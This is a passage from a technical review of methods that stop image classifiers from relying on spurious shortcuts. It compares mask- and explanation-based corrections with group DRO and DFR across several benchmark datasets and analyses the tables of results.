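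| ERM | 63.9% / 22.4% | 50.3% / 48.4% | 70.8% / 52.5% | 82.0% / 51.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 92.2% / 85.4% | 68.4% / 68.3% | 74.5% / 64.8% | 72.5% / 63.0% |
| Bounds + penalty | 93.1% / 88.1% | 70.2% / 70.1% | 76.5% / 76.0% | 83.3% / 70.9% |
| Rand-R4 | 93.3% / 88.9% | 71.1% / 69.5% | 67.2% / 66.5% | 87.3% / 78.2% |
| Adv-R4 | 93.5% / 89.5% | 72.3% / 70.5% | 79.6% / 79.2% | 85.7% / 66.7% |
| Cert-R4 | 97.0% / 94.7% | 78.2% / 78.1% | 82.7% / 82.3% | 85.4% / 71.5% |

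On three datasets, Cert-R4's worst-group accuracy was six to eight points higher than that of bounds combined with the penalty, but on ISIC it was only 0.6 points higher. Rand-R4 did best on ISIC but poorly on plants, where its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 29 points across runs. The experiments included no group DRO baseline.

The idea also works for text. Ghitu and colleagues put the word "spielberg" at the start of every positive film review in the training set and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. In the test reviews, one of the two words appeared at random. Instead of changing pixels, Adv-R4 replaced the marked words with other spurious words. Worst-group accuracy was 0.1% for ERM, 64.7% for the gradient penalty and 83.0% for Adv-R4.

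Cert-R4 has no results for this text task or for Salient ImageNet, the photograph dataset on which the other versions used a pretrained ResNet-18. Its accuracy also fell rapidly when the number of layers differed from that in the main experiments.

### Few masks and faulty masks

Ghitu and colleagues removed masks to find out how many each method needed. In their first results, the share of images with masks barely affected worst-group accuracy for any method that used weight decay. They concluded that weight decay might control robustness to the shortcut more than the masks did, or that it was at least necessary.

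This complicates the comparison with ERM, which they describe as trained without any regularization. If weight decay alone reduces reliance on the patch, some of the gradient penalty's lead over ERM does not come from feedback on explanations. A fair baseline would be ERM with the same weight decay, tuned just as carefully.

They then repeated the test, reducing weight decay in proportion to the share of masks. Worst-group accuracy fell quickly for the gradient penalty and for interval bounds, and more slowly for Rand-R4 and Adv-R4. But this test reduced both weight decay and the number of masks, so the drop may reflect weaker weight decay rather than fewer masks.

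Cert-R4 gives clearer evidence that the masks matter. It used no weight decay on decoy-MNIST, and its accuracy stayed about the same when fewer images had masks but collapsed when none did. Ghitu and colleagues say that masks on 20% of the training images are enough for R4 to mitigate a shortcut.

They also damaged the masks in four ways. Enlarging them did the most harm, because the penalty then suppressed part of the core feature. Shifting them slightly or placing them far from the patch also lowered accuracy, especially on decoy-DERM, where the masks are large. Shrinking them had little effect, which is surprising because the exposed edge of the patch still reveals the label. These results suggest that someone drawing masks by hand should avoid covering the object, even if that leaves some of the shortcut unmasked, and prefer a few accurate masks to many careless ones.

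### Masks from a sentence

*On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) replaced hand-drawn masks with a short description of the task. Its method, GALS, gives CLIP the phrases "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird" and uses Grad-CAM to find which parts of each training image match them. The map has only 7 × 7 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels. GALS then penalizes the classifier's gradients in each region in proportion to how poorly that region matches the phrases. No one has to label the images or know that the background is a shortcut.

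Petryk and colleagues tested GALS on Waterbirds with the usual 5% of counterexamples and on a version with none. With counterexamples, its worst-group accuracy was 2.9 points higher than that of the next-best method, class weighting, which gives the rarer class more weight. Without them, GALS beat an attention branch network, which learns its attention without guidance, by 15.2 points. That network was about seven points better than class weighting.

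None of the baselines in these comparisons used group labels, so the results don't show whether GALS beats group DRO or DFR when counterexamples exist. GALS also benefited indirectly from group labels through Waterbirds' balanced validation set.

Another experiment by Petryk and colleagues tests more directly what explanation feedback can add. Every waterbird in the training images was on water and every landbird was on land, so the labels could describe either the birds or the backgrounds. Petryk and colleagues kept these images and labels but changed the phrases to "nature scene", "outdoor scene" and "landscape", and tested the model on classifying backgrounds. GALS beat an ordinary network by 7.3 points on the worst group. With the original phrases, it had also beaten the baselines at classifying birds. Group labels couldn't have distinguished the two tasks, because the training images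 contained only two groups, which were the same for both tasks. However, the validation labels changed along with the phrases, so the choice of settings may account for some of the gain.

GALS can also help when nobody has identified a spurious attribute to label. On photographs of five kinds of red meat with noisy training labels, GALS raised accuracy from 67.4% to 71.2% using phrases that mentioned only "meat". The method fails when CLIP highlights the wrong region, or when the shortcut and the core feature occupy the same pixels. For the second case, Petryk and colleagues give the example of predicting a person's age when race is the spurious attribute.

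### Reading group labels off masks

A program that masks a known artifact has to find it first, so it also identifies which images contain it. In ISIC, only benign images with a patch have masks, so whether an image has a mask serves as the attribute label, and combining this with the class gives the group. Anyone who can run the gradient penalty on ISIC can therefore also run group DRO, and the masks shouldn't count as an alternative to group labels on this dataset.

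In decoy-MNIST and the plant data, every image has a mask, so having one doesn't indicate which group an image belongs to. A program could still sort the images by what is under the mask, such as the colour of the decoy, but in decoy-MNIST this would only reproduce the class labels.

Even if a mask contains the group label, it also gives the patch's location, which allows corrections that the label alone does not. With only the label, someone could delete all patched images from ISIC to keep the model from learning that patches go with benign lesions. That would discard about 45% of the dataset, and nothing in training would control how the model responds to patches in later images. With the location, a program could cover the patches and keep the lesions, or copy patches onto malignant images to fill the empty group. Neither Heo and colleagues nor Ghitu and colleagues compared their methods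 with these simpler corrections.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested an approach similar to covering the artifact. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background correlated with the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. They then tested methods that used outlines of the clothing. One added images showing only the clothing to the training data. Others penalized attributions outside the outline or trained the model so that its attributions matched the outline.

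Training on the clothing alone raised accuracy on images without the shortcut correlation by up to 4.8 points on average, compared with at most 1.6 points for the methods that constrain attributions. It helped most with corner squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, and less with the colour cast, which also tints the clothing. The attribution methods changed the heatmaps much more, raising the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points on average. The accuracy gains are somewhat overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's strength on the same test images they used to measure the gains.

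Knowing where a shortcut appears in an image can also be useful after training. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) finds regions linked to a shortcut across a whole dataset and reports that weakening them in test images can improve worst-group accuracy. A group label can't support this correction because it doesn't identify which pixels to weaken.

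These experiments don't show how much marking the location of irrelevant regions adds when counterexamples are available. Even with the strongest shortcut in Dembinsky and colleagues' data, 5% of the training images had a cue that didn't match the class. Group DRO could have upweighted those images, but the study compared only methods that use masks.

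## A direct comparison with very few minority examples

Delzer and Bender, of the Technical University of Berlin, applied both kinds of correction to the same biased models. Their April 2026 study covers DFR and group DRO, which use only group labels, and three methods based on explanations: P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD. To make the task hard, they limited most training sets to 800 images, with only eight in each minority group. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56. Earlier work had shown that DFR and group DRO do well with hundreds of minority images, but data are often scarce in medicine, where a shortcut can harm patients.

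### The datasets and the biased models

| Dataset | What the model must decide | Spurious attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Whether a small square is dark or bright | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | Opacity of a watermark in the corner |
| CelebA Blond | Whether a person is blond | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Whether tissue contains breast cancer metastases | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
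| Follicles | Whether an ovarian follicle is primordial or growing | Size of the follicle |

The first four datasets come in two variants. In the symmetric variant, the attribute matches the class in 98% of images, so two groups have 392 training images each and the other two have 8 each. In the asymmetric variant, one class is split evenly between the two values of the attribute (200 images each), and only the other class is skewed (392 and 8). Predicting the class from the attribute alone is right 98% of the time in the symmetric variant and 74% in the asymmetric one, so the shortcut is weaker in the asymmetric variant.

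Follicles has only one variant, with its natural proportions. A follicle counts as growing if it has more than one layer of granulosa cells. Growing follicles also tend to be larger, and a rule based on size alone would classify 82% of the 1,507 images correctly. The smallest group, small growing follicles, has 117 images, 93 of them in the training set.

For each of the nine variants, Delzer and Bender used ERM to train one ResNet-18, a small image network, from random starting weights. They kept the version with the highest ordinary validation accuracy. In seven variants, this network classified every training image correctly, including the minority images. On the test images, its worst-group accuracy ranged from 1.0% to 48.1%.

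Each correction then started from that network. DFR, group DRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC received the same attribute labels, so differences among these four come from how they use the labels. CFKD received no attribute labels, but a teacher judged its altered images.

### Results with true labels

The table gives worst-group accuracies. The means are calculated from the study's figures.

| Variant | Uncorrected | CFKD | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
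|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 88.3% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 78.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 63.0% | 81.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 51.2% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 14.3% | 65.4% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 52.1% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 67.9% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 55.8% | 66.1% |
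| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 45.9% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 36.2% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 54.9% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| **Mean WGA** | 22.3% | 63.4% | 35.8% | 48.4% | 47.9% | 60.5% |
| **Mean AGA** | 64.7% | 84.1% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 78.9% |

Delzer and Bender conclude that explanation-based methods generally did better and that CFKD was the most consistent. They judge mainly by average group accuracy, on which CFKD came first in six of the nine variants, compared with four on worst-group accuracy.

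The comparison between RR-ClArC and group DRO is the most informative about explanation feedback, because both methods had the same labels. RR-ClArC scored higher on seven variants, tied on Follicles and scored lower on asymmetric Camelyon17, for a mean lead of 12 points. But P-ClArC, which uses the same kind of concept vector, was no better than group DRO on the worst group. So a concept vector doesn't guarantee an advantage, and how the method uses it matters.

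CFKD's high mean comes from the two datasets with artificial shortcuts. On the four variants of Squares and Smiling, its worst-group accuracy averaged 75.5%, compared with 39.2% for group DRO and 58.2% for RR-ClArC. On the other five variants, the shortcut was already in the photographs, though the researchers had usually strengthened it by choosing which images to include. There, CFKD averaged 53.8%, slightly below group DRO (55.7%) and well below RR-ClArC (62.4%). Its average group accuracy was still higher than group DRO's, at 80.9% compared with 76.6%.

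Its worst result was on asymmetric Camelyon17, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, whereas group DRO reached 75.6%. Delzer and Bender inspected the altered images and found that some had changed cells and others a changed colour cast, as intended. They couldn't find what had gone wrong, partly because judging such images requires a pathologist.

DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy on Follicles, but only by 4.1 points. At most 24 small growing follicles were left for testing, so one image could account for DFR's lead. The other four methods had identical scores, which also suggests that the test set is too small to rank them.

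### Retraining on images the model has already fitted

In most variants, DFR barely changed the last layer's weights. It retrained that layer on eight images per group (32 in total) from the network's own training set. The network usually classified all of them correctly beforehand, so the loss was close to zero. The exception was Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group (372 in total) and the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly before retraining.

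Delzer and Bender suggest that DFR also did poorly on Squares because brightness is a simple feature, which the network may separate better in its early layers than in the features that reach the last layer. But in their own experiments, CFKD also retrained only the last layer, and it raised average group accuracy on symmetric Squares from 51.1% to 94.5%, while DFR reached 52.1%. The features that reached the last layer must therefore have contained the brightness of the square, and DFR lacked suitable images.

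The original version of DFR retrains on held-out images for this reason. Delzer and Bender did not hold images out because that would have left fewer for training the network that all five methods had to correct. They acknowledge that this probably made DFR less effective. Their choice let all five methods start from the same network, but someone who planned to use DFR would have divided the data differently from the start.

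Kirichenko and colleagues had already tried doing that without extra data. They left the minority groups out of the first round of training, so the network couldn't memorize them, and used them only to retrain the last layer. This matched group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA. On CivilComments, a network trained without the minority groups had a worst-group accuracy of 8.4%, and retraining its last layer raised that to 66.5%. Eight images per group may be too few for this to work as well, but they would at least have been new to the network.

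Group DRO was at a similar disadvantage. It normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that had usually fitted every image already, so the group losses were tiny. Delzer and Bender used strong weight decay and trained for several hundred passes through the data, sometimes more than a thousand. Group DRO still improved on the uncorrected network in eight of nine variants. Delzer and Bender didn't run it from scratch, so it's unclear how much the starting point hurt its results.

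RR-ClArC began with the same network but didn't depend on errors on the training images, because its penalty on sensitivity to the concept can be large even when every prediction is correct. Part of its lead over group DRO may therefore reflect a starting point that suited it better.

### Labels from clustered heatmaps

True attribute labels are rarely available in practice, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with labels from spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), the technique behind the heatmap clustering in *ExMap*. It has four steps:

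1. Compute a heatmap for each image, either over the pixels or over the activations of a layer inside the network.
2. Measure how similar each pair of heatmaps is, and keep only the links between close neighbours.
3. Use these links to describe each heatmap by a short list of numbers.
4. Cluster the lists, or plot them and let a person outline the clusters.

With $h_i$ for the heatmap of image i and σ for a setting that controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, the similarity of two neighbours and the matrix used in the third step are

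$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad\qquad L = I - D^{-1}S$$

The matrix S contains the similarities, and the diagonal of D contains each heatmap's total similarity to the others. The numbers come from the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. To see why, suppose the heatmaps form two clusters with no links between them, and let u be 1 for every heatmap in one cluster and 0 for the rest. Then $D^{-1}Su = u$, so $Lu = 0$, and u is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, the smallest possible. Its entries show which cluster each image belongs to. This is still approximately true if there are a few weak links between the clusters.

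Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions and outlined the clusters by hand. The table gives the share of images in each inferred group whose attribute label was correct.

| Variant | Minority groups | Larger groups |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100.0%, 81.8% | 100.0%, 99.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 100.0% | 99.2%, 98.4%, 99.8% |
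| Smiling, symmetric | 20.0%, 58.3% | 99.1%, 99.4% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric (one class only) | 72.7% | 99.6% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8% | 71.3%, 64.5%, 99.8% |
| Follicles | 76.1%, 63.4% | 87.3%, 96.5% |

SpRAy gave no usable labels for asymmetric Smiling or for either variant of Blond. The group it inferred for non-smiling faces with an opaque watermark had 30 images, of which only six (20%) belonged there.

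Some of the clusters reflected other patterns in the data. In Blond, the heatmaps often clustered by background colour instead of gender. In symmetric Camelyon17, they clustered by a black bar that covered part of a few images and happened to appear in only one class. Either pattern could itself be a shortcut, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this with. The clusters were useless for correcting the intended shortcut.

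Even the successful labels took a lot of searching, and the researchers knew which attribute to look for. They doubt that someone without that knowledge would have found the same clusters. The best layer for the heatmaps also varied by dataset. An intermediate layer gave the clearest clusters on Squares, while the others usually needed one near the end of the network.

Automatic clustering worked much better for *ExMap*, and group size may explain the difference. Delzer and Bender clustered each class separately, so in a symmetric variant they had to find 10 images among 500 (training and validation images together). ExMap pools the classes, so each value of the attribute would cover half of the images in such a variant. That should make the clusters easier to find, provided that the heatmaps don't cluster by class instead. Delzer and Bender didn't try pooling the classes.

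*Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023), a benchmark study, found similar problems with other methods of inferring groups. These methods performed poorly on subtle shortcuts, and group-robust training was sensitive to even a small share of wrong labels.

The next table shows how worst-group accuracy changed when inferred labels replaced the true ones, for the five variants that Delzer and Bender tested both ways.

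| Variant | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 4.8 → 5.0% | 50.3 → 49.0% | 37.3 → 39.7% | 53.6 → 75.2% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 50.0 → 45.2% | 58.8 → 56.0% | 63.0 → 32.2% | 81.0 → 73.8% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 34.1 → 18.8% | 4.8 → 40.8% | 27.6 → 34.6% | 32.6 → 12.6% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 60.5 → 57.5% | 75.6 → 38.6% | 65.3 → 32.2% | 54.9 → 34.7% |
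| Follicles | 70.8 → 66.7% | 66.7 → 59.3% | 66.7 → 66.7% | 66.7 → 45.8% |
| **Mean** | 44.0 → 38.6% | 51.2 → 48.7% | 52.0 → 41.1% | 57.8 → 48.4% |

RR-ClArC no longer outperformed group DRO when the inferred labels were used. CFKD uses no attribute labels, so its mean on these variants stayed at 64.1%, then more than 15 points above any other method's.

### Two validation images per minority group

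Some of these changes have little to do with the labels. On Squares, SpRAy mislabelled only about 3 of 1,000 images in the symmetric variant and 7 in the asymmetric one. Yet RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy rose by 22 points on the symmetric variant, and P-ClArC's fell by 31 points on the asymmetric one. Group DRO improved by 36 points on symmetric Smiling, even though most images in one of the inferred minority groups were mislabelled.

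Delzer and Bender blame how they had to choose settings. For every method except CFKD, they picked the model with the highest average group accuracy on the validation set. On every dataset except Follicles, that set contained only two images from each minority group. Misclassifying one of these images lowers its group's accuracy by 50 points and the average group accuracy by 12.5.

The risk of choosing a bad model by chance grows with the number of models tried. For P-ClArC, the researchers searched 156 combinations of 13 positions for the projection, two classes from which to compute the concept vector, two ways to compute it and three ways to summarize the activations. Suppose each combination produced a model that classified half of each minority group correctly. In a symmetric variant, such a model has a one-in-16 chance of classifying all four minority validation images correctly. If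 the outcomes were independent, about ten of the 156 models would do so.

Validation sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings. On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC did best on the test images with the projection after layer 6, but best on the validation images with it after layer 1. The selection also went wrong on Follicles, even though it had more validation images. The chosen P-ClArC model took its concept vector from a linear classifier and had an average group accuracy of 76.6%. With the covariance-based vector and otherwise identical settings, it would have reached 81.1%, ahead of both group DRO and RR-ClArC.

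RR-ClArC had even more settings, including a penalty weight that could range from 0.1 to ten million, and small changes to them could alter its results drastically. On symmetric Smiling with inferred labels, the 20 models with the best validation scores varied widely on the test images. One of them did almost as well as the best model trained with true labels, but it could not be identified from the validation scores. The inferred labels were therefore good enough to correct the network, and the failure was in choosing among the trained models.

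DFR and group DRO had little or nothing to tune, which made lucky scores less likely. Delzer and Bender think this made group DRO's results more consistent. CFKD avoided the problem of lucky scores by using feedback accuracy, the share of altered images whose class the teacher agrees has changed. With four altered copies of each of the 200 validation images, this measure can draw on about 800 judgments by the teacher.

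The study reports no repeated runs, so only the spread across variants indicates how reliable the means are. If the nine variants are treated as independent, the standard error is about five points for RR-ClArC's 12-point lead over group DRO and about six points for CFKD's 3-point lead over RR-ClArC. The results therefore don't establish whether CFKD or RR-ClArC has higher worst-group accuracy.

### The teacher behind CFKD

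Delzer and Bender replaced the human expert in CFKD with a teacher network, which they trained on a version of each dataset in which all four groups were the same size. The other methods had no access to those images.

The teacher also gave far more feedback than the attribute labels, which provided one yes-or-no answer for each of 1,000 training and validation images. CFKD made four altered copies of each image, so the teacher gave about 4,000 verdicts. At five seconds per verdict, a person would need about five and a half hours.

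*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* includes a control that uses CFKD's image generator to add altered training images without any teacher. Average group accuracy rose from 51.1% to 54.9% on symmetric Squares and from 51.3% to 63.1% on symmetric Smiling, and it didn't change on the other three datasets. CFKD reached 94.5% on Squares and 79.6% on Smiling, so adding generated images isn't enough to explain its gains.

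Another experiment compared teachers on a version of Squares with a weaker shortcut. A human teacher, the network teacher, and a program that checked whether the changes fell on the core feature all improved the model. A teacher that gave random verdicts reduced the model's accuracy to chance. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* argues that CFKD should tolerate occasional wrong verdicts about as well as ordinary training tolerates wrong labels.

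CFKD also improved models trained on data in which the attribute and the class were unrelated. The 2025 paper attributes this to knowledge about other, unidentified shortcuts. A simpler possibility is that the teacher was trained on better data and CFKD transferred some of what it had learned about the task, which would help any small model. Either way, not all of CFKD's gain comes from removing the shortcut under study.

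The comparison does not include a version of group DRO or DFR with as many new labelled images as CFKD had verdicts. In a symmetric variant, 4,000 more photographs from the same source would include about 40 from each minority group, five times the number in the training set. DFR did well on Follicles with 93 images per group, so the extra images might have closed much of the gap. CFKD would still be useful where no more images exist, as with a rare disease.

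CFKD's results also varied greatly with the image generator. In the 2025 experiments, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), which Delzer and Bender also used, was the only one of four generators that helped on symmetric Camelyon17. It raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, while the other three left it between 48.4% and 55.3%. CFKD also needed the most computation of the five corrections because it generates images. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) pairs CFKD with another generator, DiDAE.

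### How independent the comparison is

Delzer and Bender call their work a reproducibility study, but Bender helped develop CFKD, and both co-wrote the 2025 paper on it. That paper already reported average group accuracies for Follicles and the four symmetric variants. For CFKD, group DRO and P-ClArC, all these figures are identical in both papers, so they probably come from the same runs.

The figures for DFR's average group accuracy did change, rising from 73.3% to 82.7% on Follicles and falling from 71.9% to 63.2% on symmetric Camelyon17. The figure for the uncorrected Follicles model also rose, from 65.9% to 72.5%, although the scores after most corrections stayed the same. The 2026 paper doesn't explain these differences.

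The four asymmetric variants are therefore the main new evidence about CFKD. Across these variants, CFKD averaged 66.6% on the worst group, compared with 66.9% for RR-ClArC and 55.0% for group DRO.

CFKD's lead over DFR may also depend on the small network trained from scratch. The 2025 paper repeated the symmetric Camelyon17 experiment with UNI, a large network pretrained on pathology images. CFKD's average group accuracy was 6.8 points higher than DFR's with the ResNet-18. With UNI, the difference was 2.3 points with fine-tuning and 1.6 points with only a linear classifier trained on the network's features.

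## Whether corrected models still use the shortcut

A model can have high worst-group accuracy (WGA) while the shortcut still affects its output. Suppose a model computes the score $2x_1 + x_2$ and predicts waterbird if it is positive and landbird if it is negative. The core feature $x_1$ is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the spurious feature $x_2$ is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. A waterbird on land scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the model classifies it correctly. It also classifies the other three groups correctly, so its WGA is 100%. But replacing water with land still lowers the score by 2. If reeds hide part of a waterbird on land and $x_1$ drops to 0.4, the score is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the model classifies it as a landbird.

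A network may also encode the background in its features without using it to make predictions, because the last layer can give those features no weight. Several studies have examined the features and the last layer separately.

### The features behind group DRO's gains

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) asked in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* whether group DRO learns better features than ERM or only weights them better. They trained networks with several methods on six datasets, then replaced every network's last layer using the same procedure, deep feature reweighting (DFR). Any remaining difference in worst-group accuracy therefore had to come from the features.

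On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with the original last layers was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After DFR replaced those layers, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90% for group DRO. With the new layers, no group-robust method beat ERM by more than one or two points on any of the datasets. DFR also didn't improve the best group DRO networks, except on satellite images, where the held-out images were more recent than the training images. Group DRO's advantage over ERM therefore came largely from how its last layer weighted the features.

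The same seems to be true of weight decay, which group DRO needs to work well. On CelebA, ERM networks trained without weight decay had the lowest WGA with their original last layer, about five points below the best setting, but the highest WGA after DFR. Strong weight decay had apparently made the last layer rely less on gender without improving the features.

Waterbirds is a poor test of feature learning. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, reached 88.2% with only a new last layer trained on Waterbirds. Training the whole network on Waterbirds before replacing the last layer raised this only to 92.9%.

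These experiments measure how well a linear classifier can predict the core feature from a network's features, but the spurious attribute may be just as easy to predict. When Izmailov and colleagues fitted a last layer on one ERM network to predict the background instead of the bird, its worst-group accuracy was 91.4%.

### A new last layer trained on biased data

In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) ran the opposite test on CelebA. They froze the features of corrected networks and fitted a new last layer to the ordinary, unbalanced training data. They also fitted a linear classifier to predict gender from the frozen features and, separately, trained each whole network with ERM for 30 more passes. BFR in the table is their own correction method. All figures are means over three runs.

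| Network | WGA, original last layer | WGA, new last layer from biased data | WGA after 30 more passes of ERM | Accuracy of gender prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9% | 40.0% | 40.9% | 93.2% |
| JTT | 81.1% | 36.5% | 42.8% | 93.4% |
| DFR | 80.6% | 42.2% | 43.7% | 91.9% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 42.6% | 92.5% |
| DFR + BFR | 81.9% | 44.4% | 63.5% | 67.5% |
| Group DRO + BFR | 88.0% | 64.1% | 44.4% | 72.2% |

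Group DRO's features did no better than ERM's when the last layer was fitted to biased data. This fits the earlier finding that the two methods' features are about equally good when the last layer is fitted to balanced data.

Deng and colleagues stress that none of this proves that group DRO's original last layer uses gender. Someone who deploys the network unchanged may never see the drop to 40.7%, but the drop matters if they plan to fine-tune the network on new data with the same bias.

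BFR tries to remove the attribute from the features themselves. For each class, it penalizes the distance between the mean features of images with and without the attribute. With C for the number of classes, d for the number of features and $\mu_{c,s}$ for the mean features of class c with attribute value s, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{\lVert \mu_{c,1} - \mu_{c,0} \rVert^2}{d}$$

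The difference $\mu_{c,1} - \mu_{c,0}$ points in the same direction as a correlation-based concept activation vector fitted within one class. RR-ClArC makes the later layers insensitive to that direction, while BFR trains the earlier layers to shrink the difference. Like group DRO, BFR needs attribute labels on the training images.

Adding BFR to group DRO protected the network against a new last layer but hardly at all against further training. Adding it to DFR protected mainly against further training, though the results there had a standard deviation of 12.7 points. BFR also removed information about attributes that tend to accompany gender. With group DRO, it lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier for lipstick from 88.4% to 67.8%, but the accuracy of one for narrow eyes hardly changed (85.3% and 85.1%).

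### DFR on skin lesions

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested whether models corrected with DFR still used the shortcut, on Waterbirds and the ISIC skin lesion photographs. ISIC had no malignant images with coloured patches, so they pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. The table gives the mean accuracies on ISIC over five runs.

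| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8% after DFR, but the 85.8% is for the group that was worst under ERM. After DFR, the worst group was benign lesions without a patch, so by the usual definition worst-group accuracy rose to 77.7%.

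Their evidence that the shortcut survived comes from heatmaps. In one example image, DFR moved the highlighted area from the patch to the lesion. In two others, the lesion became more prominent but part of the patch stayed highlighted.

They then examined individual features. DFR had set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero on ISIC and 65% on Waterbirds, leaving roughly 80 and 720 of the 2,048 features. It removed some features that responded mainly to patches or other irrelevant areas. Many of the features that kept large weights responded only to the lesion, but some highlighted the lesion in images without a patch and switched to the patch when there was one. A new last layer can't separate two signals that share a feature, although it can sometimes use other features to cancel one of them.

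Le and colleagues don't measure how often a patch changes the prediction, so the size of the effect is unknown, and they acknowledge that the heatmaps may be inaccurate. The corrected model was 13 points more accurate on malignant lesions with a patch than on those without, the opposite of what we would expect if it still treated every patch as a sign of a benign lesion. DFR had fitted the last layer on images in which every patch on a malignant lesion was pasted and every patch on a benign one was real, so the model may have learned to tell the two kinds of patch apart, which would be a new shortcut. Testing the same malignant images with and without the patch would have shown the patch's effect more directly.

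*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) replaces this kind of visual judgment with a neuron spurious score, which measures how much a single neuron depends on spurious features. The paper covers both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

### Core features lost before the last layer

DFR can also underperform because a useful feature never reaches the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore gives the new classifier features from all layers. The method first trains a network with ERM. It then fits a linear classifier to all the features on group-balanced data, with a penalty that removes whole features, and keeps only the features with the largest weights. Finally, it trains another linear classifier on the selected features, again with balanced groups.

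| Dataset | WGA, DFR | WGA, features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0 ± 0.7% | 88.6 ± 0.5% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3 ± 2.6% | 69.7 ± 1.8% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8 ± 0.4% | 90.9 ± 0.5% |

The gain on CelebA suggests that the network had discarded some useful information before the last layer. The gain on HAM10000 is within the spread between runs, and results on Waterbirds got worse. With features from every layer available, most of those kept on HAM10000 still came from the later layers. When Hameed and colleagues selected features on unbalanced data instead, more came from the early layers, which they attribute to strong spurious features in those layers. Early layers can therefore supply core features missing from the last layer, but they also add shortcuts the classifier could use, so the selection still needs group labels.

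### Heatmaps and accuracy

A correction that penalizes attributions usually produces better-looking heatmaps, because it trains the model to produce them. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested whether models with better heatmaps are also more accurate on new data.

The first experiment used artificial images, and the model had to tell whether each contained one cross or two. During training, a mark in the bottom left or bottom right corner indicated the correct answer, but the corners were swapped for validation and testing. An ordinary network relied on the mark and so ranked essentially every pair of test images in the wrong order.

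One control network was trained on images in which all pixels outside the crosses had been shuffled. Shuffling removed the mark, so the network couldn't have learned to associate it with a class. The network classified the test images well, yet its heatmaps still highlighted the mark. Attribution on a shortcut therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned the shortcut. Perhaps the parts of the network that detect crosses also respond to the mark's edges.

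Penalizing gradients outside the crosses moved the heatmaps away from the mark and kept the network from relying on it, but training was unstable and the network never reached the best accuracy. It learned the task more reliably with another method, which penalizes differences between the network's activations on an image and on a shuffled copy of that image.

On these artificial images, networks whose heatmaps overlapped more with the crosses also did better on new images. In two medical imaging tasks, the disease was correlated with the hospital or with the angle of the image. Training with masks still improved accuracy on new data in these tasks, but accuracy was not strongly linked to how well the heatmaps matched the area an expert had marked.

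A model can also use a shortcut that doesn't appear in its heatmap, as in the earlier watermark example, where the gradient was zero at every training image. Similarly, Heo and colleagues' skin lesion models probably still relied on the patches after training with masks.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

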